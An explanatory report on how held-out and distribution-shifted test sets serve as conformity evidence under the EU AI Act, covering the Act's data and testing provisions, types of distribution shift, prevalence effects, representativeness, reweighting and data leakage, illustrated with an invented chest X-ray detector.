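# Held-out and distribution-shifted test suites as evidence in EU AI conformity assessment

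## What EU law requires the tests to show

A held-out test measures a machine-learning system on data that its developers did not use to build it. A distribution-shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in some known way, such as photographs with added blur or data from patients in another country. Researchers have long used both kinds of test to compare methods, and in the European Union the results will soon serve as legal evidence too. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It requires companies to show that certain AI systems are accurate and robust enough for their purpose before selling them.

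The Act's strict requirements apply only to high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is intended for a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, education, employment or critical infrastructure, unless it poses no significant risk of harm. A system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on toys and medical devices, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires an outside check before sale.

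Most duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself. In some cases it involves a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to do this work.

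### Training, validation and test data

Suppose a company wants to sell software that flags chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung. It has 10,000 X-rays that radiologists have labelled, and it splits them into three sets.

The first 7,000 images are the training data. The program adjusts millions of internal numbers, its parameters, until its answers match the radiologists' labels. A large model can memorise these images, so a high score on them means little. Training also leaves several choices open, such as the size of the network and the confidence threshold for flagging an image. The developers therefore build twenty versions, score each one on another 1,500 images, the validation data, and keep the best. The last 1,500 images are the test set. The developers run the system on them only after it is finished.

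A separate test set is needed because picking the version of a model that scores highest on the validation images tends to inflate that version's score. Suppose a developer compares twenty versions on 1,500 validation images, and each would actually answer 90% of cases correctly. Chance alone gives each measured score a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,500), or about 0.8 percentage points. The highest of twenty independent scores is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen version will show roughly 91.4% although it is no better than the others. Real versions share many of their errors, which shrinks this bias without removing it. The test images played no part in the choice, so a score on them does not have this bias.

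The Act follows this division closely in its definitions (Article 3, points 29 to 32), which the European Commission reproduces on its AI Act Service Desk. Training data are "data used for training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters". Developers use validation data to evaluate the trained system and to adjust "its non-learnable parameters and its learning process", partly to prevent overfitting, the memorising just described. A validation data set may be "a separate data set or part of the training data set". With testing data, the provider carries out an "independent evaluation", which should confirm the system's "expected performance" before sale.

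Medical researchers use "external validation" to mean testing a finished model at institutions that supplied none of its training data. Under the Act's definitions, this is testing rather than validation.

The Act requires an "independent evaluation" but does not define "independent". The more natural reading is that the provider must not have used the testing data for training or tuning. The word can hardly mean that an outsider must run the test, since no outsider takes part in the assessment of most Annex III systems. The definition of the validation set also supports the reading about data, because it allows the provider to take that set from the training set, and the Act makes no such allowance for testing data. On this reading, a provider that looks at its test score, adjusts the system and tests again on the same images has turned its testing data into validation data, regardless of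 how it labels them.

The phrase "expected performance" also affects what the test must show. Article 3 defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose", and the intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use" that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The test therefore has to confirm that the system works in the setting for which the provider sells it. If all 10,000 X-rays came from one hospital, the held-out X-rays confirm performance at that hospital. Whether they confirm anything for a buyer in another country depends on how similar the two places are. This is the problem of distribution shift, although the Act's provisions on testing never use that term.

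### What the provider must test, and against what

Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to test a high-risk system before sale, and earlier in development where appropriate, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A metric is a quantity such as sensitivity, the share of true cases that the system detects. The Act does not explain "probabilistic threshold", but the phrase would fit a statement like "with 95% confidence, the software detects at least 90% of collapsed lungs", which accounts for chance variation in the test sample as well as the score.

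The requirement to define metrics beforehand is probably the most useful part of the sentence, because a provider that chooses its metric after seeing the results can nearly always find one that makes the system look good.

Under the same article, testing also serves to find suitable measures against risks and to ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose. The provider's risk analysis must cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. This is a reason to test the X-ray software on children's images even if the instructions restrict it to adults, because a busy clinic may ignore the restriction. Tests may include time-limited trials in real-world conditions. The Act at first allowed such trials outside supervised test schemes only for Annex III systems. In July 2026, the European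 Parliament and the Council extended this permission to many regulated products through the amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

Article 10 requires training, validation and testing sets to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the intended purpose. They must have the right statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. To the extent that the intended purpose requires it, they must also reflect the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use. A provider that sells a system across the whole EU but tests it in only one city may have difficulty showing that its test data meets this requirement.

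Article 10 allows data sets to meet its quality requirements singly or in combination, so no individual data set has to be representative of everything. For test evidence, the sensible use of this freedom is to combine several test sets, perhaps one from each country of sale. The wording does not plainly stop a provider from relying on elderly patients in the training set when the test set has none. But the system's performance on elderly patients would then be unmeasured, which would make the definition of testing data hard to satisfy.

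Article 10 also covers systems that are not trained on data, such as programs built from hand-written rules. For these systems, the quality criteria apply only to the testing data. Every high-risk system therefore needs sound test data, whether or not it was trained. The article also requires providers to examine their data for bias, and Article 4a sets the conditions under which they may process sensitive personal data to do so.

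Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise in its environment or from its interactions with people and other systems. Tests on deliberately degraded inputs, such as smudged images or mistyped forms, address faults of this kind. A separate paragraph covers attacks, including inputs designed to make the model fail. Attacks need different tests, because testing with random noise gives little idea of what a determined attacker could do.

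The Act sets no numerical pass mark, required test suite or minimum number of test cases. Article 15 obliges the Commission only to "encourage, as appropriate," the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. According to Recital 74, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity depends on the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A provider whose threshold is well below what comparable products achieve would presumably struggle to defend it.

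The Act arguably has good reason not to set a numerical threshold, since no single figure could suit medical imaging, exam grading and the control of a power grid. Even within medical imaging, a sensitivity of 90% might be fine for a program that gives radiologists a second opinion but far too low for one that clears X-rays no human will look at. Without a set threshold, however, providers largely choose their own tests, and two companies with nearly identical products can choose different ones. Harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that give providers who follow them a presumption of conformity, should narrow the choice, but they are late. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15's provisions on both subjects.

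### What goes on record

With so much left to the provider's judgement, the written record matters more than it otherwise would. Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain. Point 2(g) covers the tests:

- the validation and testing procedures, with information about the data and their main characteristics;
- the metrics for accuracy, robustness and compliance with the other requirements, and for potentially discriminatory impacts;
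- the test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons".

The word "all" should be read literally, so if the X-ray software failed its first test at a second hospital and passed after retraining, both reports belong in the file. The dates also let readers check whether the threshold was set before the result was known.

The annex also requires the provider to explain why its metrics are appropriate for the system and to state the system's accuracy both overall and for specific persons or groups. Small and medium-sized companies, and firms somewhat above that size, may submit the documentation in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept, but they must meet the same requirements on accuracy and data.

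The provider must give part of this information to the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority (here, the hospital). Under Article 13, paragraph 3(b), the instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system and "which can be expected" in use, along with the accuracy metrics. They must also describe any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect those levels. Where appropriate, they must include the system's performance for specific groups of people and relevant information about the data sets, including the test set.

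The results of shifted tests therefore affect what a provider must tell its customers, as well as what goes in the assessment file. Once a provider has measured that its software misses more collapsed lungs on images from portable X-ray machines, the weakness is a known circumstance, and the provider must tell the hospital about it. This gives providers an incentive not to run the test, since they would then have less to disclose. The word "foreseeable" partly limits that incentive, because providers can expect hospitals to use portable machines.

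### Who checks the results

For Annex III systems outside biometrics, Article 43 prescribes self-assessment under Annex VI, *Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act. It examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also verifies that the design and development process, and the plan for monitoring the system after sale, are consistent with the documentation. Nobody outside the company has to see the test set or rerun the tests. A tool that ranks job applicants can therefore enter the market on test evidence that only its maker has judged, although the authorities may examine the documentation later. If self-assessment proves too weak and enough notified bodies exist, the Commission can require notified bodies to assess these systems by adopting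 a delegated act, without a new law.

A stricter rule applies to biometric systems that identify people remotely, sort them into categories by their physical traits or recognise their emotions. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards, or the common specifications the Commission issues in their place, may choose between self-assessment and a notified body. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, it must use a notified body. Where police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

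For products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, the provider instead follows the procedure that the product law already prescribes, and the AI requirements become part of it. This spares companies a second assessment, as the Commission intended from the start. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) map the resulting routes in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They work at the German Accreditation Body, which assesses and monitors the organisations that carry out such checks. Their main objection is that whether an AI system counts as high-risk depends on product law. Those laws sort products by the need for third-party assessment, and legislators set the categories with other dangers in mind. An AI component can therefore fall outside the Act's requirements because the product around it seems harmless. Jacobs and colleagues also doubt that several of the borrowed procedures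 are suitable for assessing AI.

The objections concern the rules as they stood before the 2026 amendment. The new text of Article 43(3) partly addresses the second objection by extending the assessment of regulated products to the provider's quality management system under the Act and adding the periodic audits of Annex VII. The first objection stands because high-risk status still depends on the product law.

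Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid the notified body if it has followed harmonised standards throughout. The amendment confirms that the manufacturer keeps this option when the product has a high-risk AI component. It may use the option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A notified body therefore does not always check a high-risk system, even in a regulated product.

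### What a notified body may demand

Annex VII gives a notified body powers over the evidence when it takes part in the assessment. These powers apply to biometric systems assessed under Annex VII, and the amended Article 43(3) extends the most important ones to regulated products.

Under point 4.3, the notified body examines the technical documentation and, where relevant and necessary for its task, receives "full access to the training, validation, and testing data sets used", through a remote connection if needed. Access to all three matters because an assessor with only the test set could not tell whether some of its images are also in the training set.

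Under point 4.4, the notified body may require the provider to supply further evidence or carry out further tests. If the provider's own tests do not satisfy the notified body, it "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate". The words "as appropriate" soften this duty, and the sentence does not specify where the notified body should find test data. An assessor who reruns the software on the provider's 1,500 images will catch a false calculation. To learn whether the software works elsewhere, however, the assessor needs reliably labelled images from hospitals that the provider never used. Such collections are expensive, and the annex does not provide a shared one.

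Under point 4.5, the notified body may see the trained model and its parameters only after a reasoned request, when all other reasonable means of verification have proved insufficient, and subject to the law on trade secrets. For most test evidence, this restriction is less of an obstacle than it looks, because an assessor can feed inputs to a finished system and score its outputs without knowing its parameters.

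If the system does not meet the requirements, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the fault lies in the training data, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the notified body audits the provider periodically and may run additional tests during those audits. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, so the test evidence applies to a particular version of the system. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

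### Dates, and the position of medical devices

None of these requirements binds high-risk systems yet. They were to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. Standards and national authorities were late, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved both dates. The requirements will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems high-risk under Annex I from 2 August 2028.

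Many systems already in use will be exempt from these requirements for longer. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it may keep selling that model without any assessment under the Act, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

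Some duties could also be narrowed before they take effect. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify where the requirements of Articles 9 to 15, among others, may be limited for regulated products. Limits are allowed only if the product law already provides equivalent protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The amendment also moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, where hardly any of the Act applies directly, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery law instead.

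Medical devices remain subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. MedTech Europe, the industry's association, acknowledged this in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) on the day of the political agreement, 7 May 2026, and it is a credible source because it had lobbied for the opposite result. The law firm Taylor Wessing reads the outcome the same way in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. Only a narrow group of devices that manufacturers may certify themselves, such as certain devices in the lowest risk class, may fall outside the requirements. Software that detects collapsed lungs would normally need assessment by a notified body under the Medical Devices Regulation, so it would be high-risk, and its provider should plan for August 2028.

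AI medical devices are in Section A for now, with the testing duties described above, but a proposed reform of the device laws could change that. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), put forward in December 2025, would also amend the list in the AI Act's Annex I, according to its full title. TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies with a commercial interest in independent testing, warned in September that the reform would take medical devices out of the Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). Parliament's health committee has since largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS in *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, and TÜV-Verband responded by warning again about exemptions from the AI Act. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, Redacción Médica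 reported in *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The Council must also agree before the proposal can become law.

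## Defining the conditions of use and the claim to be tested

Before collecting test data, the provider has to turn the intended purpose into a claim that a test could refute. A purpose such as "helps hospital staff find collapsed lungs on chest X-rays" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify how many collapsed lungs the software must find, in which patients, or how many false alarms it may raise.

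The X-ray software is the example from here on, with more details, all still invented. Its provider wants to sell it to hospitals in five Member States and has gathered a new test set of 8,000 chest X-rays (films) from ten hospitals. Of these, 400 (5%) show a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). The provider claims a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.90. The specificity claim means that the software should leave 90% of the films without a collapsed lung unflagged. The lowest sensitivity the provider would accept is 0.85.

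### From a purpose to a refutable claim

These figures mean little until the provider specifies under what conditions they should hold. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues argue in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. A provider that calls its system robust must specify which aspect of performance should remain stable ("robustness of what") and which changes in input the system should withstand ("robustness to what").

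The choice of performance measure depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A filter that selects safe videos for children should reject some harmless ones rather than let a harmful one through, whereas a shop may tolerate false alerts if its cameras catch most shoplifters. The X-ray software is more like the shop's cameras. Its provider sets the minimum on sensitivity because a missed collapse can be fatal, while a false alarm mostly takes up a radiologist's time.

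Tamponi and colleagues identify the relevant changes in input from the use case, the data and the type of model. They compare two published studies of medical image classifiers. In one, researchers subjected a classifier of kidney cancer tissue to six kinds of deliberate attack. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. The comparison shows how far robustness tests can differ between similar products. It is weaker evidence that the products required different tests, since a tissue classifier will also receive images from unfamiliar laboratories and scanners. A provider would do better to list every plausible change and give reasons for leaving any out of the tests.

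For the X-ray software, the claim might read: "Version 1.0, at its factory threshold, detects collapsed lungs visible to a panel of radiologists with a sensitivity of 0.90 (at least 0.85) and a specificity of 0.90. This applies to frontal chest films of adults, taken on fixed or portable machines in emergency departments and wards in the five countries."

Counting only abnormalities "visible to a panel of radiologists" can raise the measured sensitivity. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested a commercial product at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. They used CT scans, which show far more than X-rays, to confirm each abnormality, but counted it as a target only if radiologists also judged it visible on the X-ray. The measured sensitivity would probably have been lower if they had counted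 everything on the CT scans. Either definition is defensible if the provider chooses it before seeing the results.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), describes how to get from such a claim to a decision in its guide to robustness. The guide is not legally binding. AESIA wrote it to help providers until harmonised standards are ready, and it expects the draft standard prEN 18229-2 to become the main reference for accuracy and robustness. It also planned to update the guide after the amendment of the Act, which followed in July 2026. The method has six steps:

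1. Set the robustness objectives and the metrics for them.
2. Plan experiments based on statistics, mathematical proof, observation or a mixture of these.
3. Run the experiments and record the results, the data sets and the system's outputs.
4. Analyse the results against the metrics from step 1.
5. Interpret them across all the experiments, including how they have changed over time.
6. Decide whether the system is robust enough, and if it is not, return to the step that needs correcting.

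AESIA illustrates the method with software that assesses employees for promotion. The provider in this example sets a threshold for each of four properties, including how stable the outputs are when the inputs vary slightly. It finds a mathematical proof impracticable and combines statistical and empirical tests. It also stores every experiment with the model version it tested, which would help any provider produce the dated test reports that Annex IV requires.

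Step 6 needs more caution than AESIA gives it. A provider whose system falls short may add objectives or metrics, redesign the experiments or correct the analysis, and repeat this until the system reaches the goal. This is ordinary engineering during development, but in the final test it would conflict with Article 9's requirement to define the metrics beforehand. The safe course is to run this loop on validation data and settle the objectives, metrics and test plan before anyone opens the test set.

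### Three kinds of distribution shift

Some notation makes the "robustness to what" part of the claim easier to write. Let X be the input, here a film, and Y the correct answer, here "collapsed" or "not collapsed". P stands for probabilities in the training data and Q for probabilities in use. P(X) describes how common each kind of film is, P(Y) how common each answer is, and P(Y|X) how likely an answer is for a given film. Distribution shift means that P(X, Y), the probability of each combination of film and answer, differs from Q(X, Y). Researchers distinguish three main ways this happens.

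In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and answer does not:

P(X) ≠ Q(X), while P(Y|X) = Q(Y|X)

A hospital with many elderly patients would be an example, if a given film means the same at any age. Performance can still fall, because the model may have learned the relation poorly for films that were rare in training. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, showed the effect of age using UK Biobank health data. They trained models on 90,000 participants to predict who smoked, and tested them on 9,000 others. Models trained on younger people predicted smoking among older people less well than models trained on people of similar age.

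In label shift, the answers become more or less common, but each class looks the same as before:

P(Y) ≠ Q(Y), while P(X|Y) = Q(X|Y)

For example, collapsed lungs are more common in a trauma unit than in an outpatient clinic. If nothing else differs, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, because sensitivity depends only on what films with a collapsed lung look like, and specificity only on what the other films look like.

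In concept shift, the same input calls for a different answer:

P(Y|X) ≠ Q(Y|X)

*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain hazy patches on chest X-rays, which doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. Two hospitals might also disagree about whether a very thin rim of air counts as a collapsed lung. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) see no clear remedy for such differences except the slow work of aligning the labels or redoing some of them.

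The definitions overlap because a change in prevalence alone also changes P(Y|X). This follows from Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y) / P(X), and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets it out in a table. A faint line on a film is more likely to be a real collapse in a trauma unit than in a routine check before surgery, even if both departments define a collapse the same way. To tell the cases apart, the provider has to check whether P(X|Y) has changed too. If it has not, the cause is label shift, which is much easier to correct.

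Castro and colleagues add a distinction that is useful for images, because a film measures the patient's anatomy imperfectly. In acquisition shift, the measurement changes, as when a new detector produces a different picture of the same lung. In manifestation shift, the disease itself takes a different form. For example, patients in a trauma unit might have large collapses, while those on a ward that performs lung biopsies have small ones. Either shift can alter sensitivity even if prevalence stays the same.

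In practice, the shifts tend to occur together. Castro and colleagues describe a hypothetical prostate cancer model trained on sharp research scans of mostly younger men and then used on images from ordinary hospital scanners. Both the patients and the image quality change, and the model may have wrongly learned that image quality indicates the risk of cancer. According to *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, two data sets can show no measurable difference and still have arisen in different ways. The provider therefore needs to know how each hospital collected its films, as well as the statistics of the data.

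### How prevalence changes the value of an alarm

Label shift leaves sensitivity and specificity alone, but it can transform a radiologist's experience of the software. The share of alarms that are correct, known as the positive predictive value, depends on the prevalence p:

correct share = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The table applies this formula to 1,000 films, with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.90.

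| Prevalence | Films with a collapsed lung | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (enriched test set) | 200 | 180 | 80 | 0.69 |
| 5% (the provider's test set) | 50 | 45 | 95 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 99 | 0.08 |

About two in three alarms are correct at 20% prevalence, but only one in twelve is correct at 1%, and staff may well begin to ignore them.

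Low prevalence is realistic. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* reports collapsed lungs in 0.38% of cases referred from an emergency department. At that rate, about 3% of the invented software's alarms would be correct. Niehoff, Kalaitzidis and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application*, tested a Siemens product on 499 consecutive patients at four German hospitals, of whom ten had a collapsed lung. The software found seven and raised 23 false alarms, so 23% of its alarms were correct despite a specificity of 95%. The product that Basar and colleagues tested had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, yet only 19 of its 40 alarms for collapsed lungs were correct. Prevalence in their study varied by hospital, from none of 299 patients in Istanbul to 17 of 250 in Izmir.

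Overall accuracy, the share of all films that the software classifies correctly, would hide the problem. In the invented example it is 0.90 at every prevalence, while a program that never raised an alarm would score 0.99 at a prevalence of 1%. Other popular metrics change with prevalence. For *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues trained classifiers for 30 medical image tasks and compared scores on a balanced test set with scores on sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Without recalibration, accuracy differed by up to 0.18 and the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of correct alarms, by up to 0.46. Only the proportions of the classes changed, so these differences come from prevalence alone. Godau and colleagues recommend estimating the prevalence at the place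 of use and using it to calculate an expected cost, which weights each kind of error by its frequency there and its seriousness.

The provider can still legitimately enrich its test set and then recalculate the share of correct alarms for each prevalence its customers are likely to see. Without enrichment, at a prevalence of 1%, it would need about 40,000 films to obtain 400 that show a collapsed lung.

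The recalculation assumes that the added cases resemble those in ordinary use, but often they do not. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026) used CT scans as the reference and analysed 114 sides of the chest with a collapsed lung and 340 without, a prevalence of 25%. Patients whose doctors order a CT scan are likely to be sicker than most, and their collapses may be easier to see. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports that the share of correct biopsy recommendations rose from 29% to 95% as the assumed prevalence of cancer rose from 5% to 70%, but similarly warns that the calculation could not establish how the system would perform on a different mix of cases.

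### Listing the conditions of use

To decide which shifts to test, the provider needs a list of the ways in which use may differ from the training data. Basar and colleagues name several that could explain differences between hospitals, including the direction of the X-ray beam, portable or fixed machines, detectors, image processing and local workflow. For the invented software, the list might begin like this:

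| Source of difference | What to record |
|---|---|
| Site | Country, type of hospital, emergency department or ward |
| Device | Manufacturer, fixed or portable machine, detector, image processing |
| Population | Age, sex, body size, other lung diseases, size of the collapse |
| Season | Winter infections, which change both prevalence and the appearance of other films |
| Operator | Training of the radiographer, patient standing or lying down |
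| Workflow | All films or only suspicious ones, before or after treatment with a chest drain |

The list should cover changes over time as well as differences between places. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* includes a consensus recommendation that dataset makers document changes in population, medical practice and equipment. Some of these are gradual, such as an ageing population, and others sudden, such as a new laboratory test. If a hospital plans to replace its X-ray machines next year, images from the old machines may be poor evidence of how the software will perform with the new ones.

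The provider also needs to estimate how common each condition is. Aviation researchers have developed a procedure for this, because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects developers to define the operating conditions of an AI component and show that the data cover them. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers use real-world data if they exist, otherwise simulations, then assumptions based on physics, and finally expert judgement or existing standards. If none of these is available, developers mark the condition as undefined and investigate further. The X-ray provider could start with its customers' imaging records, which show how many films come from portable machines.

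### What "representative" can mean

The provider can now use the list to ask whether its 8,000 films are "sufficiently representative", as Article 10 requires. The Act does not define the phrase, and statisticians have long used "representative" in several senses. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, contrast a sample that mirrors the proportions of a population with one that covers all its relevant parts, whatever their proportions. They reviewed 108 papers that introduced data sets at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021. In 66 papers the aim was coverage, and in 15 it was to mirror the population's proportions, while ten simply asserted that their data were representative.

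A proportional test set gives a direct estimate of average performance but contains few examples of rare conditions. If one of the five countries accounts for 4% of the collapsed lungs, a proportional set of 400 would include only 16 from there, too few for a useful estimate for that country. A test set designed for coverage might include 80 from each country, but its overall average would not describe any real population. The provider can estimate both performance in rare conditions and average performance by oversampling the rare conditions and then weighting the results back to their true proportions, as survey researchers do. Since Article 10(4) concerns the particular setting of use, the weighted design seems the best fit when the budget allows only one test set.

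Every sense except coverage requires knowing the true proportions. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown.

Suppose that, according to hospital records, 40% of the films in use come from patients who are lying down, compared with 10% of the test set. Stefani and colleagues measure such gaps with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of q × ln(q/t) over all categories, where q is a category's share in use and t is its share in the test set. In this example the divergence is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9), or about 0.31. They suggest treating values below 0.05 as excellent and values from 0.30 to 0.50 as poor, though these are rules of thumb and not regulatory limits.

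They rejected the more familiar chi-squared test because, with large data sets, even trivial differences come out as significant. If women made up 52% of the 8,000 test films and 50% of the films in use, the mismatch would be highly significant on that test (p < 0.001), even though the divergence would be only 0.0008.

The divergence can also be low when the test set lacks a condition found in use. Stefani and colleagues assign an empty category a nominal share of one in a million to keep the result finite. By that rule, a test set that lacked a condition found in 0.5% of use would have a divergence of about 0.04 and count as excellent. This is one reason to check coverage separately, as they also recommend. The check should include combinations of conditions, since a test set may contain films from portable machines and from all five countries, but portable films from only one country.

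### When reweighting works and when it fails

The provider can correct the imbalance in patients' positions by weighting each film by its category's share in use divided by that category's share in the test set. Suppose the same proportions hold among the 400 collapsed lungs, so that 40 belong to patients lying down. The software finds 30 of these (75%) and 333 of the other 360 (92.5%). The unweighted sensitivity is 363/400, or about 0.91, slightly above the claimed 0.90. Weighted to match use, it is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.925 = 0.855, well below the claim and barely above the minimum.

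The correction makes the estimate less certain, because it gives each film of a patient lying down a weight of 4 and every other film a weight of two thirds. By the usual approximation (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights), the 400 cases carry about as much information as 200 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also corrects only for conditions the provider has recorded. If the test patients lying down were mostly young accident victims and those seen in use are mostly elderly, the figure of 75% may itself be wrong.

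Weighting cannot make up for a condition that is missing from the test set. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart failure data set that includes only men. No choice of weights will give it the sex distribution of the general population. In the formula, the weight would be infinite because the share in the test set is zero. If none of the ten hospitals supplied films from portable machines, the provider has no measurement of how the software performs on them. It can collect such films before the sale, or limit the intended purpose to fixed machines and treat portable use as foreseeable misuse.

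## Separating test data from training data

Even a test set that matches the conditions of use perfectly can produce too high a score if information from it has reached the model. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that the model or its developers have information during testing that they would not have in real use. A test with leakage is also hard to present as the "independent evaluation" that the Act requires.

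Assigning individual records at random is the simplest way to split data, but it often leaks information between the training and test sets. The X-ray provider might assign each of its 10,000 development films at random, 70% to training and the rest to validation and testing. But patients with a collapsed lung usually have several films, because doctors check whether the lung has re-expanded. If a patient has two films and one is in the test set, the other has a 0.70 probability of being in the training set. If a patient has four, the probability that at least one of the other three is in the training set is 1 − 0.3³, or about 0.97. The test would then mostly measure performance on patients whose other films were used to train the software.

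### Eight types of leakage

Much recent work on the subject builds on a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. The survey covers 22 papers that identified errors in 17 research fields. All 22 reported leakage, which affected 294 studies in total. The survey sorts the errors into eight types, illustrated here with the X-ray software.

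| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | Developers report the score on the training films |
| Preprocessing on all data | They copy the rare positive films to balance the classes, and only then split the data |
| Feature selection on all data | They use every label to choose which image measurements the software will use |
| Duplicates | The archive holds the same film twice |
| Illegitimate inputs | The software reads a field that staff fill in after the diagnosis |
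| Temporal leakage | Developers train on films from 2025 and test on films from 2022 |
| Dependent samples | One patient has films on both sides |
| Sampling bias | The test set leaves out borderline cases |

Earlier writers did not count sampling bias as leakage, since it can occur without information from the test data reaching the model. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because, like other forms of leakage, it inflates the estimate of the model's performance.

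To see how much such errors matter, Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars that came with complete code and data. Four claimed that complex models such as random forests far outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in exactly those four. One research team had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two had wrongly reused a data set with values already filled in, and one had used inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome. After correction, the complex models were no better in three of the papers, and in the fourth their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

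The figure of 294 is a minimum, because most reviewers read the papers but not the code. It is also not an error rate, because the survey includes only fields where someone has looked for mistakes and found them. Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. One entry covers law, where reviewers found pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers.

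As a remedy, Kapoor and Narayanan propose an information sheet with 21 questions, which would have exposed the errors in all four civil-war papers. A reader without the code and data cannot check the answers, but a notified body with access to the training, validation and test data could check many of them.

Two later studies measured which leaks do the most damage, something that counting papers does not show. Both compared the same analysis with and without one deliberate leak. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) used eight data sets, and *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) used 2,047. Both used tables of data and classical models, so their figures are only a rough guide for image software.

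### The same patient or device on both sides

*Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* shows how this leak works, using brain recordings (EEG) from a data set on depression. A classifier reached an AUC of 0.9996 when segments of one person's recording could fall on both sides of the split, and 0.939 when each person was kept on one side. The researchers then trained another classifier only to recognise individuals, without any diagnoses, and looked up the diagnosis of each person it named. This gave an AUC of 1.000, so recognising people was enough for a perfect score. The 0.939 suggests, however, that the recordings also contain a real signal of depression.

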